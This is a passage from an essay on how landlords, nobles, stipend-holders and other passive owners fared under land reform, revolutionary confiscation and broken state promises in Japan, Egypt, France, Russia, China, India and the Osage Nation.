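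The magazine was praising its own government's policy, but it was right about inflation. Still, rice bonds could not make up for a low price or a low interest rate. If a landlord could have earned a real return of 10 percent elsewhere, the bonds were worth about 77 percent of their face value. The shares soon fell in price, and many small landlords sold them cheaply. A few large families kept theirs and became industrialists.

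### Mexico and Egypt

Mexico's reform transferred far more land. The constitution of 1917 let the state expropriate private estates for landless villages, according to Country Studies' *Land Tenure*. Over about 80 years the state distributed 103 million hectares, or 52 percent of the country, according to *Procede*, though some of this was government land. The law promised owners bonds, but most Mexican owners received little or nothing.

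American owners could not vote in Mexico either, but they had the support of a powerful government. In the mid-1930s President Lázaro Cárdenas took millions of acres from hundreds of Americans without compensation (Dwyer, 2008, *The Agrarian Dispute*). In a July 1938 note, the US Secretary of State demanded "adequate, effective and prompt compensation" (*Foreign Relations of the United States*). In 1941 Mexico agreed to pay $40 million to settle American claims, including those for farmland.

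The army officers behind Egypt's 1952 land reform wanted to help the rural poor and to weaken the large landowners who had dominated politics. Moshrif (2025), in *Long-term Land Inequality and Post-Colonial Land Reform in Egypt (1896-2020)*, describes the compensation as ten years' rent, well below the market price, paid in 30-year bonds at 3 percent interest. The royal family received no compensation.

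An Egyptian landlord who had collected 1,000 pounds a year in rent would have received 10,000 pounds in bonds, which paid 300 pounds a year in interest. In 1964 the government canceled all further interest and announced that it would never redeem the bonds (Forte 1978, *Egyptian Land Law*). If the landlord had received his bonds in 1953 and kept them, he would have collected at most eleven interest payments, totaling 3,300 pounds, or about three years' rent.

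By 1970 the state had sold about 817,500 feddans, an eighth of Egypt's farmland, to some 342,000 families. The richest 1 percent of landowners held 42 percent of private farmland in 1952 and still held 27 percent in 1980. Some of them lost more in the 1960s, when President Gamal Abdel Nasser sequestered the property of about 15,000 people. They kept legal title, but the state took control of the property and its income. Egypt's highest court ruled this illegal in 1974, but anyone who got land back had one year to sell whatever exceeded the ownership ceiling.

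Egyptian landlords who stayed below the ceiling could keep their land, but rent control cut their income for decades. The government capped rents at seven times the land tax and by 1966 had made tenancies effectively permanent. A 1992 law raised the limit to 22 times the tax and let owners evict tenants from 1997, according to Saad. The law affected about a million tenant families on more than 1.5 million feddans, according to MERIP's *Class, State and the Reversal of Egypt's Agrarian Reform* (1993). Families who had kept the title, unlike those who had held land bonds, could therefore recover much of their income after forty years.

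Converting the payments into years of rent makes the five countries easier to compare. Taiwan's figure is based on the capped rent, and Japan's on the assumption that rent had been half the crop.

| Country | Years of rent promised | Years of rent received |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, from 1903 | 25 | 25 |
| Taiwan, 1953 | 7 | 5 to 7 |
| Egypt, from 1952 | 10 | about 3 |
| Japan, 1946–50 | 4 | about 0.1 |
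| Mexico, from 1915 | varied | usually little or none |

These figures exaggerate Ireland's lead, because land usually sells for fewer years' rent where interest rates are high. Still, landlords did best in the one country where they could refuse to sell. Political weakness alone doesn't explain the other results. Taiwanese landlords probably had little more political power than Japanese ones, but they received far more because their bonds paid in crops and their government, unlike Japan's, did not leave the price fixed through years of rapid inflation.

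### Why absentees lost the most

An absentee landlord lives away from the land and takes rent from those who farm it. Japan's law defined absentees only by where they lived. A landlord who lived in the next village lost all the land he rented out, while one who lived in the same village as his tenants could keep about a hectare of it.

Absentees were easy to remove because their tenants already ran the farms without them. Officials could also identify absentees by checking addresses, while a resident landlord could claim to farm the land himself. And because absentees lived elsewhere, they had few ways to influence how villages applied the law. In Japan, elected local committees drew up the purchase plans, typically with five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land.

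Resident landlords had more ways to save their land than absentees, and those who could pass as farmers often kept more of it than those who openly lived on rent. Ouchi says quite a few in Japan took fields back from tenants, legally or illegally, and farmed them. Forte says successful farmers in Egypt avoided the ceiling on landholdings by registering land in relatives' names and bribing officials to ignore it.

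### Where landlords could block reform

Egypt's parliament considered several land reform bills before 1952 but passed none, according to Country Studies. The officers who seized power that year did not need parliament's approval to enact land reform.

Reform in India was uneven because each state made its own land laws. In the 1950s the states abolished the rights of the zamindars, who collected rent from farmers and paid part of it to the government as tax. A court in Bihar struck down that state's law in 1951, but the national parliament quickly amended the constitution to protect such laws. The zamindars received some compensation and could often keep land they claimed to farm themselves.

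Ceilings on landholdings in India achieved much less. Landowners were powerful in most state legislatures, and the laws took so long to pass that families had time to divide their holdings among relatives, some of them fictitious. Some families evicted their tenants to count as farmers. Less than 2 percent of India's farmland changed hands under the ceilings. Kerala and West Bengal, where communists led the government for long periods, did more to help tenants.

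In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos ordered land reform in 1972 after declaring martial law, but it covered only rice and corn land, which spared the sugar and coconut estates. Democracy returned in 1986, and two years later a Congress full of landowners passed a broader law with generous exemptions. Companies that owned estates could give their workers shares instead of land. Hacienda Luisita, a sugar estate belonging to President Corazon Aquino's family, used this exemption in 1989. The Supreme Court did not order it to distribute the land until 2011.

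### When rulers redistribute land

In *Autocracy and Redistribution*, the political scientist Michael Albertus (2015) found that dictatorships redistributed more land than democracies. Many economists and political scientists had expected the opposite, because poor people can vote in democracies. The book uses detailed data on Latin America from 1930 to 2008 and a global dataset that begins in 1900. Its main measure is how much farmland a state takes each year without full compensation and gives to people with little or no land. It counts land bought at market prices separately.

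Albertus argues that land redistribution requires a ruler whose main supporters are not large landowners, a condition Albertus calls an elite split, and who faces few institutions that can block him, such as an independent legislature or courts. Rural unrest makes redistribution even more likely. Albertus traces elite splits to four sources, including foreign occupation, as in Japan, and ethnic differences between rulers and landowners.

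A ruler at odds with landowners has a motive to take their land, because they could otherwise use their wealth to weaken or remove him. But rulers may have had other motives too. Early reform in Mexico was mainly meant to stop peasant rebellions, according to *Historical Notes on Mexico's Land Reform*. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) builds on Albertus's work and argues that some dictators redistribute land to head off democracy. Any of these motives could produce more reform under dictators with few constraints, so that pattern can't show which mattered most.

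Outside Latin America, more than 80 percent of redistributive reforms happened when both of Albertus's conditions held. That figure alone doesn't show that reform was more likely under those conditions, because they may have been just as common in years without reform. *Autocracy and Redistribution* therefore also analyzes years without reform, and finds that redistribution was most frequent when both conditions held.

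This is good evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't prove that elite splits and weak institutions caused the reforms. A lost war or a revolution can bring in new rulers, weaken parliament and lead to land reform. A ruler who already plans to seize estates may close parliament first. Researchers also must judge whether a ruler was split from landowners, and knowing that he later took their land could affect that judgment. The reforms weren't all independent either, since the United States encouraged those in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan within a few years of one another.

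Albertus tries to address some of these problems by studying Peru and Venezuela in detail. Both conditions changed over time in each country, so he can compare each country with itself at different times. This makes the causal argument more convincing, but the statistics still can't predict how much a particular landlord's risk would rise if his allies lost power.

Albertus's later book, *Land Power* (2025), looks mainly at what happened after land changed hands, including effects on economic growth and racial and gender inequality. It also covers governments that took land from indigenous people and gave it to settlers. The landed elites in the 2015 book were targets partly because they were powerful enough to threaten a ruler. Indigenous people in places such as the United States and Australia had hardly any say in the governments that took their land, and they usually received much less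 for it than Irish landlords did.

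## Revolutionary confiscation in France, Russia and China

Land reforms usually took only farmland, and landlords often kept a house in town, some savings or a small farm. Revolutionary governments took much more. In France they seized the property of the Church and of people who had fled the country, and in Russia and China they eventually took almost all private land and businesses. Researchers have since traced some of the former owners' families and found that many descendants did well, but in Russia and China they did so by working, while some French nobles got their property back.

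### Church land and the assignats

In November 1789 the French National Assembly put all Church property at the nation's disposal, mainly to deal with the state's debts. In return, the state promised to pay the clergy. Deseau estimates that about 6 percent of France's land passed from the Church to the winners of public auctions between 1790 and 1795.

Selling that much land took years, and the government needed money immediately, so it issued assignats backed by the land. These were interest-bearing notes at first and ordinary money from 1790. The treasury was supposed to burn the notes it received for land, so that the value of the land would limit the number in circulation. But wartime printing raised the total from 400 million livres in the first issue to about 45 billion by early 1796.

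Buyers who still owed money on their land gained a windfall when the assignat lost value. Under the early rules, someone buying a farm could pay 12 percent at once and the rest over twelve years. If he still owed 8,000 livres when assignats had fallen to 10 percent of their face value, he could clear the debt with notes worth 800 livres in silver.

Buyers needed some money, so the auctions mostly helped people who were already well off. Bodinier (1991), in *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le departement de l'Eure*, followed every sale in the Eure department of Normandy. Middle-class townspeople bought more than half of the land the state sold there, and peasants bought about a third. Only 94 of the roughly 7,000 buyers of Church and Crown property were nobles, but they bought 16 percent of it. Finley, Franck and Johnson (2021), in *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, found that the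 auctions made landholding more unequal and farming more productive, though other districts caught up during the nineteenth century.

The Church never recovered this land. The revolutionary government stopped paying the clergy in 1794. Napoleon resumed their salaries after an agreement with the pope in 1801, but the pope had to accept the sales. Even the Catholic kings who ruled after Napoleon did not seriously consider giving the land back, and they sold Church forests that the state had kept.

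### The estates of the émigrés

The second wave of confiscation targeted the émigrés, people who had left France during the Revolution, many of them to fight against it. The online magazine The Cud puts the number of noble émigrés at 16,431, about one in seven of the 110,000 to 120,000 nobles. But one émigré could endanger a whole family's property. In the Eure, the area Bodinier studied, emigration affected between a third and half of noble families.

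The French government froze émigrés' property in the spring of 1792 and decided in July to sell it. In 1793 it made emigration a crime punishable by banishment and "civil death", which ended a person's legal rights and gave his property to the state. It also canceled gifts that émigrés had made since July 14, 1789, so the state could still take an estate that an émigré had given to his brother.

Under a law of 1795, the state went further and claimed an émigré's inheritance while his parents were still alive. A parent could keep the first 20,000 livres. The parent, the other heirs and the state divided the rest equally, with the state taking the émigré's place. A widow with 80,000 livres and two sons, one of them an émigré, would have lost 20,000 livres to the state.

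Families used these rules to buy land back cheaply. The sisters of one émigré paid 262,999 livres for a château and 319 hectares, but the state received only 59,364 of this because the rest belonged to the family. Other families claimed unpaid dowries, arranged divorces or bid through front men. Nearly all the émigrés were men. Only about twenty women from the Eure followed their husbands abroad, and the women who stayed could defend the family's claims.

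The table shows Bodinier's figures for noble land in the Eure through the Revolution. The amounts confiscated and sold include a little land that belonged to commoners.

| Noble land in the Eure | Hectares | Share of original holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Owned before the Revolution | 125,000 | 100% |
| Confiscated | 80,000 | 64% |
| Sold by the state | 23,000 | 18% |
| Lost after families bought land back | 16,000 | 13% |
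| Lost after counting nobles' other purchases | 7,500 | 6% |

The state never sold most of the confiscated land. It kept the large forests, partly because the navy and the ironworks needed wood. Napoleon's government granted the émigrés an amnesty and returned their unsold property, and the restored monarchy later gave back the forests. Two dukes had owned 35,000 hectares between them, mostly forest, so the average understates the losses of ordinary noble families.

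The final figure of 6 percent is for the nobility as a class and doesn't show how individual families fared. The largest noble buyer, a former chancellor named Maupeou, acquired 1,460 hectares of Church land, but most nobles whose land the state sold never got any of it back. The figures also leave out feudal dues, which every lord lost without compensation.

The Eure is one of more than eighty departments, and nobles may have done worse elsewhere. But the historian Robert Forster argued in a 1967 article on the survival of the French nobility that many noble families across the country kept or regained their land.

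### The indemnity of 1825

Louis XVIII, a brother of the executed Louis XVI, took the throne in 1814 and promised that buyers of confiscated land could keep it. He had little choice, because people of every political camp, including strong royalists, had bought some. Mary I of England had accepted the sale of monastic land for much the same reason.

The royalists compensated the émigrés with money instead. A law of 1825, known as the émigrés' billion, gave them perpetual government bonds paying 3 percent. Officials valued what each family had lost and subtracted the debts that the state had paid on its behalf, which sharply reduced many awards. Nobles in the Eure had debts equal to more than a quarter of their wealth. Victims of the confiscations there received bonds with a face value of about 13 million francs, but half of the claimants got no more than a few hundred francs a year, and one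 got 16 francs.

Political connections still mattered. The Duke of Orléans, the king's cousin, had a gross claim of 1,282,000 francs but had inherited debts of over 5 million, so the normal rules would have given him nothing. The king adjusted the calculation, and the duke received 1,667,000 francs.

The law paid nothing for furniture, silver or lost income. Suppose a family lost land worth 100,000 francs in 1793 and received bonds with the same face value in 1825. If the land had paid 4 percent a year, the family had also lost 128,000 francs in rent. The bonds then paid 3,000 francs a year and the family had no tenants to manage, so its wealth was more passive than before. Its great-grandchildren would have suffered from holding bonds instead of land, since inflation destroyed nearly all the value of French government bonds between 1913 and 1950.

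### Noble fortunes in Paris after 1807

Estate records from Paris suggest that nobles as a group regained much of their position among the rich. *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, by Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, uses the records of everyone who died in the city in ten separate years between 1807 and 1902. In 1807 the richest 1 percent left 51 percent of all wealth, and more than two-thirds of adults who died left nothing. The share of nobles among the richest Parisians then rose until 1847.

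Some of this recovery required no work. The sale of convents and monasteries had put so many buildings on the Paris market that all property prices fell. As the population grew, prices recovered, and any family that had kept its houses became richer. Napoleon also gave his leading officers land and money along with their titles, and the indemnity of 1825 helped the older families.

The records can't show exactly how much the old nobility regained. Piketty and colleagues count Napoleon's new nobles as aristocrats, so a rise in the aristocratic share doesn't mean the dispossessed families had recovered. Some of the old nobles were still abroad in 1807, which makes the starting point artificially low. But the estate tax did not cover government bonds until 1850, so the records omit any indemnity bonds that families had kept. There are also no comparable figures from before the Revolution.

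After 1847 French nobles fell behind because industrial and financial fortunes grew much faster than theirs. Less than 1 percent of the population was noble in 1902, but nobles still made up about 13 percent of the richest 1 percent and over a quarter of the richest 0.1 percent. The nobility probably lost less of its position to the Revolution than to economic growth over the following century.

### Expropriation in Russia

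The day after they seized power in November 1917, the Bolsheviks issued the Decree on Land, which abolished private estates immediately and without compensation. It handed the estates, with their livestock and tools, to local peasant committees. The Church and the imperial family lost their land too. In many districts peasants had already started dividing up the estates, so the decree partly legalized these seizures. Russian nobles had been selling land for decades, and by 1914 they had parted with about half the land they held after the serfs were emancipated in 1861.

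Over the following year the government took most other sources of passive income. It nationalized the banks in December 1917, stopped dividends, repudiated the tsar's bonds and abolished the inheritance of large estates. In June 1918 it nationalized large-scale industry. A decree in August let local authorities take over the more valuable houses in towns of more than 10,000 people, and officials moved working-class families into the larger apartments. By the end of 1920 nationalization covered even workshops with an engine and more than five workers.

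The Soviet constitution of 1918 also denied the vote to people who lived on unearned income, such as interest or rent. In practice, losing the vote could mean losing rations, housing or a child's place at university.

Hardly anyone in Russia recovered property. The government returned some small houses to their owners after 1921, when it relaxed its economic policy. Some former landlords stayed in the countryside and farmed peasant-sized plots, but in 1925 the government ordered their eviction. More than a million people emigrated, including much of the old elite. When communism ended, some Eastern European countries returned estates or factories to the owners' descendants, but Russia did not.

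### How educated Russian families adapted

The political scientist Tomila Lankina has argued that the revolution leveled Russian society much less than people assume. She focuses on the meshchane, a legal class of townspeople such as shopkeepers, craftsmen and teachers. They made up 10.7 percent of the population in the 1897 census, compared with 1.5 percent for nobles and 77 percent for peasants. Many were small-scale rentiers who let a room, or just the corner of one, to students and seasonal workers.

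The meshchane lost their property but kept their education. Most Russians were peasants who could not read, so the Bolsheviks needed people they regarded as class enemies to run hospitals, schools and factories. Stanford CDDRL's *The Surprising Persistence of Pre-Communist Social Structures in Russia* (2024) gives Lankina's account of three ways educated families adapted. Young people joined campaigns to teach peasants and workers. Prominent nobles and merchants found refuge in museums, archives and libraries. Doctors and other professionals often kept their jobs while the state reorganized their institutions. Older women who had stayed behind passed the family's values on to their grandchildren.

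Lankina and Libman (2021), in *The Two-Pronged Middle Class*, tested the long-term effects by matching 423 districts of the 1897 census to about 2,000 modern ones. They expected places with many meshchane in 1897 to have more educated and entrepreneurial populations a century later, and therefore more competitive politics. In Russia's 1996 presidential election, votes were spread more widely in such places. The effective number of candidates, which is higher when several candidates win large shares of the vote, averaged 3.32. It would have been about 0.45 higher in a district where 30 percent of people had been meshchane than in a district with none.

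The association is real, but it is only indirect evidence about families. The study compares places, whose populations changed enormously through war, deportation and migration, and it measures voting instead of income. Towns with many meshchane may also have differed in other lasting ways. Lankina and Libman control for early industry, religion, location and modern wealth, but acknowledge that this can't rule out every other explanation. The family histories show more directly that some people kept their professional standing. Estimating how common this was would require knowing, for example, what share of Soviet doctors came from such families, and whether that share was lower than in countries without a revolution.

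The evidence on aristocrats is more relevant to passive owners. Between 1922 and 1928 the Soviet government allowed private trade, and many of the traders had been in business before the revolution. Aristocrats' memoirs suggest that they either looked down on trade or did not know how to do it. They were also conspicuous, and the authorities persecuted them especially harshly, so a lack of commercial skill only partly explains their failure to recover. But merchants had well-known names too, and some of them started again.

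### Landlords and capitalists in China

Chinese communists were redistributing land in the areas they controlled well before they won the civil war. A law of October 1947 abolished landlords' ownership there, and the Agrarian Reform Law of June 1950 extended the reform to most of the country. The government took landlords' fields, draft animals, tools, surplus grain and extra houses in the countryside without compensation. By early 1953 around 300 million peasants had received about 47 million hectares, more than 40 percent of China's farmland.

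In China's land reform, village meetings gave every family a class label. Under the official rules, a landlord was someone who owned land, did little or no farm work and lived mainly on rent. A family that worked its own fields but also hired laborers was usually classed as "rich peasant", and the 1950 law let rich peasants keep most of their land. Under the law, then, landowners who farmed lost less than those who lived on rent. The meetings were often violent, and estimates of the number of landlords killed range from several hundred thousand to a few million.

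In principle, surviving landlords received the same amount of land as everyone else and had to farm it themselves. They soon lost this land too, when the government merged private plots into collective farms in the mid-1950s. Children inherited the landlord label from their fathers, and it could keep them out of universities, good jobs and the Party until the government began removing such labels in 1979.

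Factory owners did better at first, because the government wanted them to keep production going. In 1956 it turned nearly all remaining private firms into joint ventures that it controlled. It valued the owners' shares at about 2.4 billion yuan and promised 5 percent interest a year for seven years. It later extended the payments, but stopped them in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, and never paid the principal.

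An owner whose share the government valued at 10,000 yuan would have received 500 yuan a year. Ten years of payments come to 5,000 yuan, worth about 3,900 in 1956 at a 5 percent discount rate. The true loss was larger, because officials tended to undervalue the shares and owners could hardly object.

Few of these people could live on the interest. About 1.14 million of them shared roughly 120 million yuan a year, or around 105 yuan each, when an average state employee earned about 600. Most therefore depended on a salary, and many stayed on as managers or technicians in their old firms. But a small number of families with large holdings received enough to live very comfortably for a decade.

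Rong Yiren, whose family had owned one of China's largest textile and flour businesses, handed over his mills in 1956 and became a vice mayor of Shanghai. He lost his position in the Cultural Revolution. In 1979 China's leaders wanted foreign investment and asked him to set up a state investment company, because he understood business and had relatives and contacts abroad. He became one of the richest people in the country only after this appointment.

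### The grandchildren of China's old elite

In *Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020), Alesina, Seror and colleagues used household surveys to compare three generations of Chinese families. They counted landlords and rich peasants as the old elite, and used archival records to check how unequal each area had been before the land reform. The revolution leveled the population at first. The elite's children, who grew up under Mao, had lost their parents' economic advantage.

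The grandchildren regained part of it, earning about 16 percent more than people whose grandparents had not belonged to the elite and completing about 11 percent more years of schooling. They were also more likely to believe that hard work leads to success and to accept inequality. The study attributes the rebound to knowledge, skills and values that parents passed on at home, and to family networks that survived the revolution.

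None of this restored a passive income like the rent many of the grandparents had lived on. Someone who earns 16 percent more than average still has to work for almost all of it. The comparison covers only families that survived and stayed. The landlords whom villagers killed left fewer descendants, and many of the richest families fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the effect on all elite families could be larger or smaller.

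Timing probably mattered as well. Chinese universities brought back competitive entrance exams in 1977, and private business became legal again over the next few years. Education and an interest in business would have helped the grandchildren much less if they had reached adulthood in 1966. Their parents presumably had some of the same values but few chances to act on them.

### The sons of American slaveholders

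In the American South, by comparison, slave owners lost one huge asset but kept others. Emancipation freed nearly four million people during and after the Civil War, almost entirely without compensation to their owners, but it did not take the owners' land. Some freed people had hoped to farm the 430,140 acres that the government seized under a wartime law of 1862, but the government had returned all of it to the original owners by 1867, according to *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* (2021).

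Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used census records to compare white Southern families that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Families with more slaves had lost substantially more wealth by 1870. But by 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of families that had owned fewer slaves, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely.

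This design is better than simply comparing rich and poor families, because both groups started with the same wealth and presumably had similar schooling and connections. But it measures recovery only relative to other rich white Southerners, who had also lived through a war that impoverished the region. The census also stopped asking about wealth after 1870, so researchers must judge the sons by indirect measures such as occupation.

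Ager and colleagues found that marriage and connections to other elite families were more important to the planter families' recovery than inherited skills and entrepreneurship, so work and skill alone do not explain every recovery. A planter's son with little money could still marry a merchant's daughter or get a job through his father's friends. Such help can spread wealth within an elite only if some of its members have kept theirs.

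Southern planters also belonged to a group that regained political power. White Southerners took back control of their state governments in the 1870s and then stripped most Black men of the vote. An individual planter therefore did not need to hold office himself. In 1865 President Andrew Johnson excluded Southerners with more than $20,000 of taxable property from his general amnesty, so they had to ask for a personal pardon. *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* compares convention delegates just above and just below this limit. Those above it were much less likely to hold office afterward but ended up no poorer.

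### Recovery without useful work

Most of the recovery in Russia and China came through work. The Bolsheviks tolerated doctors from the old middle class because they needed doctors, and the grandchildren of Chinese landlords did well once employers could pay more for educated workers. A class whose labor had no value could not have recovered this way, because even if its children inherited a love of learning or a belief in hard work, nobody would have had a reason to pay them for it.

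The French nobility is a partial exception, because many nobles recovered property without doing anything useful. In the Eure, the state had sold less than a third of what it confiscated, so most of it could still be returned. Wives and sisters had stayed in France and still had legal rights. Most importantly, later rulers favored the nobles. Napoleon wanted to reconcile the old elite with his regime, and the Bourbon kings were indebted to the émigrés for their loyalty. The Church, by contrast, had owned land in every part of the country but had no heirs who could bid at the auctions, and no later government was willing to upset the buyers for its sake.

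The families' success also depended partly on money. A noblewoman could buy back her brother's farm only if she had savings or could borrow, and many nobles were already in debt. In Russia and China, relatives could not buy anything back, because the state seized their money too and did not intend to sell the land.

Passive owners can therefore recover from a revolution if it is incomplete and a later government wants their support, but they may wait a long time. A noble who lost his estate at 40 in 1793 would have been 72 when the indemnity became law.

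## Groups that lived on guaranteed payments

Nobles and landlords could sometimes hide, sell or buy back their property, but people who live on a stipend have only a promise that somebody else will keep paying. People who lived on a state dividend from an automated economy would be in the same position. Governments made such promises to Japan's samurai, the garrison families of China's Qing dynasty, India's princes and the Osage of Oklahoma. The governments eventually stopped paying the samurai, the garrisons and the princes. The Osage kept their legal claim, but other people took much of the money.

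### Japan's samurai

Before 1868 most samurai, Japan's hereditary class of warriors and officials, lived on a rice stipend from the shogun or a regional lord. They made up 5 or 6 percent of the population (Sakeda and Akita, *The Samurai Disestablished*). The government that replaced the shogun in 1868 first cut the stipends of the losing side. In less than two years it reduced those of the shogun's own retainers by about 82 percent (Nakamura, *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*).

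In 1871 the government abolished the regional domains and took over all the remaining stipends. Conscription ended the samurai's monopoly on military service in 1873, but in 1876 the stipends still cost the government about a third of its revenue. It had already offered to buy out the stipends, usually for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. About 95,000 samurai accepted, and many quickly spent the money on living costs.

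In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds. The table uses Nakamura's figures.

| Yearly stipend | Recipients | Bonds, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Average interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 3,026 yen |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 98 yen |
| Under 100 yen | 262,317 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 29 yen |
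| Stipends that owners could already sell | 35,304 | 10 | 10% | 26 yen |

A poor family needed 100 to 120 yen a year. The average low-ranking samurai received about 8 sen (0.08 yen) a day in interest, while a laborer earned 24 sen.

Inflation then made the bonds worth even less. The government printed money to fight a revolt in 1877, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880. Bond prices fell, and many samurai sold. Samurai in districts that had received about a third of the bonds held only 18 percent of the original amount by 1882–83. Consumer prices fell over the next few years, but this mostly helped the people who had bought the bonds.

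The revolt began in Kagoshima, where samurai held nearly all the bonds that paid 10 percent. They had received ten years' stipend in bonds, so the annual interest equaled their old stipend. No one else got terms this good, so money was probably not their main grievance. Their leader, Saigo Takamori, had enthusiastically supported a plan to cut and buy out the stipends while in government in 1872. The army took eight months to defeat them, and the government did not restore the stipends.

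Peasants had more success. After huge riots in late 1876, the government cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of the land's value. The government got most of its revenue from that tax and needed the peasants to keep farming, but it no longer needed the samurai to fight.

The lords also did well. In 1869 the government let each of them keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income, which was often more than he had been spending on his household. The nobles later pooled their bonds in a bank of their own, which a leading minister, Iwakura Tomomi, helped set up because he feared that they would be ruined. The bank lent most of its money to the state and paid dividends of 10 to 12 percent. It closed in the financial crisis of 1927 and reopened after a reorganization.

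Most of the officials who abolished the stipends were former samurai, but they lived on government salaries. Some samurai outside the government agreed with them. In 1874 Abei Iwane complained to his governor that local officials would not let him give up his stipend. He wrote that a person who takes unearned income for even one day "deprives someone in his country of a day's labor". But only 10 to 20 percent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends, so the class as a whole had not consented.

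### The Qing banner garrisons

The Manchus who conquered China in the seventeenth century organized their soldiers and their families into the Eight Banners. Members served the dynasty as soldiers and officials, and in return the state was supposed to pay them forever. The state barred them from trade and most other work except farming, and they needed permission to travel more than about 13 miles from Beijing. Rhoads's *Manchus and Han* (2000) estimates that there were about 300,000 banner soldiers in the late Qing and perhaps six million banner people, slightly more than 1 percent of China's population.

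The number of paid posts hardly changed while the population grew. A private in Beijing received 36 taels of silver a year (a tael is a little over an ounce) and some grain. If there was one soldier for every twenty banner people, as Rhoads estimates, the silver came to less than 2 taels per person. Beijing probably had fewer people per soldier, since company records from 1904 suggest that about half the men there had posts. But prices had also risen, and in the late nineteenth century the court cut the stipends by 30 to 40 percent.

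By then the bannermen had lost much of their military value. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, the dynasty had to rely on new armies of Han Chinese, the ethnic majority. It still paid the bannermen for another half century, probably because they were its own people and it trusted them to guard the palace. An edict of 1865 allowed them to leave the banners and find other work, but officials never really carried it out.

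The dynasty abdicated in February 1912 under a negotiated agreement. The new republic promised to pay the emperor 4 million taels a year and to keep paying the banner soldiers until it found them another livelihood. It made these promises to avoid a long war and possible foreign intervention, so it had much less reason to keep them once the emperor had stepped down.

In provincial cities where bannermen had fought to the end, the stipends stopped immediately. Those who surrendered gained very little by it. The new authorities in Jingzhou promised six months of rations and delivered three, and those in Guangzhou stopped paying in the summer of 1913. Beijing's bannermen did better, perhaps because Manchus made up 20 to 25 percent of the capital's population. But by the early 1920s the government paid them only three times a year, and each payment was worth barely more than ten debased copper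 dollars. The stipends ended in late 1924, when the warlord Feng Yuxiang took control of Beijing, expelled the former emperor from his palace and stopped his subsidy too.

The government tried to find the bannermen other work, without much success. In 1912 officials in Jingzhou sent thousands of them to other towns with $30 each. Most had no trade, and they soon came back as poor as before.

Bannermen who had land kept their income longer than those who had stipends. In the early nineteenth century, the state was short of money and moved 698 households from Beijing to Shuangcheng in Manchuria, where it gave them land in place of stipends, according to *State-Sponsored Inequality*. Manchus still owned 83 percent of the farmland there well after 1911. They kept their land until the communist land reform, more than twenty years after the stipends in Beijing ended.

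### India's princes

When Britain left India in 1947, princes ruled more than 500 states that the new government wanted to absorb. Most of the states joined within two years. In return, the government promised the princes tax-free yearly payments called privy purses, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed.

In December 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the princes' purses without compensation. In the upper-house debate, recorded in Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), A. P. Jain, a member of the governing party, said that in the 1940s some princes had been delaying and one had declared independence, so India had made concessions to persuade them to join. He said these concessions had since become "irrelevant". This was a textbook commitment problem, because the princes had already given up the territory that gave India a reason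 to keep its promise.

By 1970 the purses cost only about 48 million rupees a year, a tiny part of the budget, so saving money can't have been the main motive. In the official statement of reasons for *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971), the Government of India objected that the purses and privileges were "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". This is close to Arendt's explanation of why people resent wealth without a visible function. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi also had a political reason to act, because several princely families had joined the opposition.

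The constitutional guarantee delayed the abolition of the princes' purses by about a year. The lower house approved abolition in 1970 by 336 votes to 155, according to Legal Service India, but the bill fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes, and the Supreme Court overruled him. Gandhi called an election, won a large majority and amended the constitution.

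Some princes argued in court that the purses were the price India had agreed to pay for their states. The Supreme Court of India unanimously upheld the abolition of the purses in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993). The main opinion said that a moral obligation can't be turned into a legal one, and a separate opinion said that Parliament could always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest.

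Critics warned in 1971 that a state willing to break this promise might next repudiate its loans and pensions. India repudiated neither. It still needed lenders and civil servants, but it no longer needed the princes. The princes kept their palaces and other private property, so the richest of them stayed rich. Many minor princes had only ever received small purses.

### Osage headrights

The Osage had bought their reservation in what is now Oklahoma, and prospectors found large amounts of oil there in 1904 and 1905. In 1906 Congress divided the land among the tribe's members but kept the minerals in common, with the federal government as trustee. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the mineral income. The arrangement was supposed to last 25 years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 1978.

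By the mid-1920s an Osage headright paid about $13,000 a year, several times what most American families earned. But local courts appointed guardians, usually white businessmen or lawyers, for Osages whom officials considered incompetent to manage money. Under a 1921 law, an adult without a certificate of competency generally received only $4,000 a year. The government or a guardian controlled the rest. Some guardians stole this money, and others sold their wards goods at inflated prices. A government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million by 1925.

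Headrights also passed to heirs, which gave outsiders a reason to marry Osages and kill them. William Hale, a rancher, arranged the murders of several relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman married to his nephew, so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to her husband. Investigators counted about two dozen suspicious Osage deaths in the early 1920s, and the true number was probably much higher. In 1925 Congress barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from anyone of at least half Osage ancestry. Non-Indians could still acquire headrights in other ways, and by 2011 non-Indian owners held about 30 percent of them.

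The government was a poor trustee long after the murders. A federal court found that between 1972 and 2000 it had failed to collect all the oil royalties and had invested badly what it did collect. In 2011 the government agreed to pay the tribe $380 million for losses to its trust funds and interest income, according to the Interior Department's *Osage Tribal Trust Settlement*. After legal fees, this came to $155,136 per headright. Royalties missing since 1972 were 39 years late by then, and many of the people owed money must have died.

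The government also settled with dozens of tribes besides the Osage over mismanaged trust funds. In 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement over the land and accounts it managed for individual Native Americans.

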